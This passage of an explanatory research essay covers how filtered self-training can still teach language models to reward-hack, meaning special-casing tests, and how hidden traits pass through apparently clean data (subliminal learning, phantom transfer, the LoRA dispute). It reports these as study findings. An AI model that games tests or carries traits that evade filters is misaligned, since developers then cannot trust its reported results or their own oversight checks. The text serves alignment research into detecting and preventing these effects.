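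The experiment had four steps:

1. A system prompt (an instruction placed before the problem) told the model to pass the tests, even by special-casing, or it would get no reward. With this prompt, 28% of its programs were hacks.
2. The researchers drew ten attempts per problem, used a language model to select honest ones, and removed any remaining hacks. This left 146 solutions, each with the model's reasoning and an honest program.
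3. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these solutions without the system prompt, a change they call re-contextualisation.
4. They tested the model on new problems of the same kind, both with and without the prompt.

The fine-tuned model hacked significantly more often than before, even though every program in its training data was honest. The hacking rate fell when the researchers kept the system prompt they had used to generate the samples in the training data.

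The likely cause is the reasoning, which the filter did not check. Half of the training solutions mentioned the tests in their reasoning, 32% included a plan to pass them, and 20% identified one as wrong. In the problem about the smallest integer, the reasoning identified the mistake and discussed adding a condition to get round it, but the final program was correct. Training on this example without the system prompt teaches a model to consider special-casing when nobody has suggested it.

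Azarbal and colleagues also trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's honest solutions. Re-contextualised training increased hacking in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had high hacking rates before training. Every model, however, hacked more after re-contextualised training than after standard training. It seems that honest programs discourage hacking while the accompanying reasoning encourages it, and that which effect is stronger depends on how the model already behaves.

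### Objections to the experiment

Readers of the post asked whether the result was surprising, given how suspicious some of the published reasoning looked. Azarbal replied that most of the reasoning did not look suspicious. In a random sample of ten solutions, two were as suspicious as the published examples, one was borderline and seven looked innocent. The data also looks clean to someone who reads only the programs. But the reply only partly answers the objection, because two or three in ten is a large share when 1.2% was enough to matter in Countdown-Code.

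One reader suggested that the filter itself might add to the effect. If it removes most solutions to problems where hacking is tempting, it leaves problems where the model rarely hacks. On those, the closest the model comes to hacking may be talking about a hack without carrying it out, and training would reinforce that. Azarbal pointed out that choosing from ten attempts had often yielded an honest solution even to the tempting problems. She still predicted that halving the number of solutions that mention tests would reduce the effect, by about 40% for GPT-4o-mini and 70% for the other models.

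Another reader doubted that the training programs were all honest, since a language model had judged them. Azarbal replied that with only 146 solutions, she could read many of them herself, and that she had searched the rest for suspicious words. She found and removed two or three hacks that the judge had missed. The effect also appeared in a multiple-choice version, where the model picked one of two programs, so no judge was needed.

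A stronger objection is to the choice of baseline. Azarbal and colleagues reported that re-contextualised training on honest programs produced nearly as much hacking as standard training on hacks alone. But the standard training kept the prompt that asked for hacks, so the model may have learned mainly to follow instructions. A developer who wanted to produce a reward hacker would remove that prompt, and when the researchers did so and trained on hacks, they got the most hacking. Training on honest programs instead of hacks therefore does reduce hacking, by more than the headline comparison suggests.

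The post calls the training and test problems identically distributed. A commenter noted that the outputs still differ, because the filter removes every hack in training and none in the test. This is another reason to keep a filter running whenever the system is in use, since it would still catch the dishonest programs even if training had made the model more inclined to write them.

Nobody knows how much of the effect came from the visible reasoning. Readers suggested training on the programs alone, and Azarbal agreed this would be a useful test. If hacking still rose, the programs would have to contain some trace of the prompt that a reader can't see. The effect transferred to GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, which suggests that visible reasoning plays a part. But it was strongest in GPT-4o-mini, the model that wrote the data.

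### Traits carried by lists of numbers

Alex Cloud and others demonstrated hidden traces of this kind in 2025 under the name subliminal learning. In their standard experiment, one copy of a model, the teacher, gets a system prompt stating that it loves cats, then continues lists of random numbers. A filter keeps only outputs that consist entirely of numbers in the right format. A second copy, the student, trains on the remaining lists without the prompt. When the student is asked for its favourite animal, its answer is often "cat".

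An outcome filter cannot remove the trait here, because no single list contains anything wrong. The trait comes through small shifts in the numbers the teacher chooses.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, summarise the original theoretical explanation, which depends on the teacher and student starting from the same weights (the numbers inside a network that training adjusts). A simplified version goes as follows:

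1. Let θ be the starting weights, and suppose that the teacher acquires its trait through a small change d, giving it the weights θ + d.
2. On any input, the teacher's outputs differ from the original model's by about J·d, where J is a matrix showing how much each output changes with each weight.
3. The student starts at θ and takes a small training step to bring its outputs closer to the teacher's. If the loss is the squared difference, this step changes its weights by a positive multiple of Jᵀ·J·d.
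4. The overlap between this step and d is a positive multiple of dᵀ·Jᵀ·J·d, which equals |J·d|² and can't be negative.

The student therefore moves in the teacher's direction, or at worst at right angles to it, whatever the inputs are about. A student that started from different weights would have a different J in step 3, and the overlap could be positive or negative. The argument doesn't establish how far the student moves or whether the trait will show in its behaviour. It also assumes that the student is trained on the teacher's exact outputs, whereas SFT uses samples of them.

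*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) explains the effect as the student learning a steering vector, a single direction in its internal activity that acts much like the teacher's system prompt. Different models represent the same concept with different directions, which would explain why transfer between them usually fails. The paper reports the same mechanism with training data made of code and paraphrases, which are closer to ordinary fine-tuning data than lists of numbers are.

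Traits other than favourite animals can also transfer. *Beyond Owls* (2026) trained a Qwen3.6 model to count letters in words, then trained a student on that model's filtered answers to ordinary instructions. The student became better at counting letters.

### The dispute over LoRA

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, June 2026) argues that the effect comes from fine-tuning with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves a model's original weights unchanged and learns a small correction to them. For a weight matrix W, the correction is a product B·A of two much thinner matrices. Their shared inner dimension, the rank, limits how many independent directions the correction can use, a limit that full fine-tuning does not have.

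Using 10,000 lists per animal, Nief and colleagues found that the trait transferred most strongly at middle ranks, more weakly at lower and higher ranks, and not at all with full fine-tuning. Transfer also depended heavily on the prompt. One student was trained on lists from a wolf-loving teacher, with Qwen's default system prompt in place. When tested with the same prompt, it mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers about animals. With an empty prompt, it did so in only 12.9%, compared with 8.9% for the original model. The researchers concluded that subliminal learning is fragile and an unstable way for traits to spread.

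Two later papers disagree about LoRA. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) tuned the learning rate separately for each rank. The peak at middle ranks disappeared, and transfer fell steadily as the rank rose. With 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student.

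They attribute this to regularisation, meaning anything that limits how freely a model can fit its training data, such as a low rank. Penalties on large weight changes had a similar effect. With them, a rank-256 student acquired the preference about as strongly as an unpenalised rank-8 student, or more strongly. Adding distinct training examples also strengthened transfer, but repeating the same ones did not have the same effect. Full fine-tuning could pass on the trait too, but it needed orders of magnitude more data than a rank-2 adapter. For each setting, Feng and colleagues reported results at the learning rate that transferred the trait most strongly while the student still wrote coherently, so their percentages show how much transfer is possible rather than how much a typical training run would produce.

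Tang and colleagues also found transfer with full fine-tuning in Pythia-160M, a very small model. Their larger result concerns shared starting weights. They trained students on number lists from many teachers and compared each student with controls whose teachers had no preference. The table shows how often a student's preference exceeded that of every control, and the typical size of the increase in those cases.

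| Pythia teacher and student | Students that exceeded every control (%) | Median rise in the probability of naming the animal (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97 | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47 | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16 | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19 | 0.8 |

Transfer therefore does not require shared starting weights, but it is much stronger and more reliable within one model. In Pythia, how often the teacher used each number explains part of the effect. Replacing the teacher's lists with random numbers drawn to match those frequencies preserved 40–92% of the effect within one model, but only 5–36% in OLMo, another family. Many of the strongest results between different Pythia models came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability.

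These replies undermine the claim that LoRA alone causes subliminal learning, but not the more practical finding that full fine-tuning on a moderate amount of data passes on little of a hidden trait. A developer who wants to keep γ close to the original model might, as a precaution, use a low-rank adapter or penalise changes to the weights, but in these experiments both choices strengthened the trait.

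Stricter filters have had limited success. Feng and colleagues also studied a variant called phantom transfer, in which a teacher that favours something, such as the United Kingdom, answers ordinary instructions. A language model given the target then removes any answer with even a subtle sign of the preference, yet the preference still transfers. Follow-up work found that people and language models could often identify the preference by reading the remaining answers, so the filter had left detectable signs of it in some of this data.

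Another approach is data attribution, which estimates how much each part of the training data contributed to a behaviour, so that a developer can delete the parts that contributed most. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) finds it unreliable. Most methods could identify the most influential tokens, but training on the tokens they rated least influential sometimes produced as much subliminal learning as training on a random selection.

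### Samples made without a bad prompt

Ordinary filtered self-training has no cat-loving teacher and no prompt that encourages cheating. In the first round, the same model writes the samples and trains on them, so d in the derivation above is zero and the student has no new hidden trait to copy. The only new influence is the filter, which makes a trait more common if it goes with passing and less common if it goes with failing.

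Suppose a model considers special-casing in ten of 100 attempts and does it in five. If all the other attempts are honest and correct, a filter that catches every hack leaves 95 solutions, five of which mention special-casing. The share of suspicious reasoning falls from 10% to about 5%. Hacking likewise fell when Azarbal and colleagues trained on honest solutions under the original prompt. When sampling and training use the same prompt for a single round, false passes therefore seem much more dangerous than hidden traits.

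Developers often generate samples with extra instructions or hints, then remove this extra text before training. STaR used the correct answer as a hint, and Wu and colleagues used most of a human solution. The purpose was harmless in both cases, but the structure is the same as in re-contextualisation, and the model may learn whatever habits the hint produced. For example, a model that works backwards from a known answer could learn to justify a conclusion it has already reached.

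Later rounds of expert iteration also separate the teacher from the student. In ReST-EM, the model that generates the second round's samples has already trained on the first round's, while the student is the original model again. The two share starting weights, the condition under which hidden traits transfer best. If false passes in the first round taught the model to game its tests and the developer then repaired the filter, the second round's samples would contain no visible hacks but might still transmit some of the tendency. This possibility follows from the set-up, but nobody has shown it in ReST-EM. The transfer could well be too weak to notice, particularly with full fine-tuning. The developer could avoid the risk by going back to the first round and sampling again with the repaired filter.

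The same reasoning applies to a model that has already been through reinforcement learning. Its own samples can preserve a hidden trait it already has but can't give it a new one. If a developer uses those samples to fine-tune an earlier, better-understood version, that version may acquire the trait.

### What human demonstrations avoid

Human demonstrations avoid the strongest form of subliminal learning, because a person doesn't share starting weights with the model. The argument that any imitation pulls the student towards the teacher therefore doesn't apply. A model can still learn the preferences that affect what people write, but only from patterns in the text. The advantage disappears if people get a language model to write their demonstrations, especially a version of the model being trained.

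Human demonstrations can also include false passes, because people game tests too, as some teachers do when their pay depends on their students' scores. If as many people cheat on a hard problem as solve it, half of the demonstrations that pass the filter are dishonest, just as with a model's samples. People may be less likely to cheat than a model under strong selection, but showing this requires evidence about those people and how they were paid, because the filter accepts honest and dishonest passes alike.

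Human data can also lose its context. A programmer who gets a bonus for passing tests is like a model prompted with the same incentive, and a dataset that records only the code leaves out the bonus. Worked solutions transcribed from people thinking aloud include shortcuts they considered and rejected, which short official solutions leave out. This detail made the transcribed solutions more useful for training in Simonds and Lau's experiment, but it could also teach a model to consider shortcuts.

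Selection can even put a hidden trait into a dataset that no biased author wrote. In logit-linear selection, another method that Feng and colleagues studied, the developer starts with existing pairs of preferred and rejected responses. A model scores each pair by how much a system prompt, such as one expressing a love of owls, shifts its own preference towards the preferred response. The developer keeps the highest-scoring pairs and trains a student to favour the preferred responses. The student can acquire the trait from natural or synthetic preference data, although the scoring model wrote none of it. A developer who lets a language model choose the best human demonstrations might therefore pass on some of that model's preferences, although logit-linear selection targets a trait deliberately and an ordinary quality filter does not.

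Trusted examples can also be useful alongside an outcome filter. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) describes a method that rewards a model both for passing a check and for producing outputs that a second network, the discriminator, can't distinguish from a set of examples. The researchers tried it on Countdown-Code with examples from o4-mini, 10% of which were hacks. The model briefly began to hack around step 30 of training, then almost stopped, and its accuracy nearly matched that of a model trained with the exact check. They suspect that once hacking became common in the model's outputs but not in the examples, the discriminator used it to identify the model's outputs, which lowered the reward for hacking. This protection depends on most of the examples being honest. If most of them had involved rewriting the test, hacking would have made the model's outputs look more like the examples.
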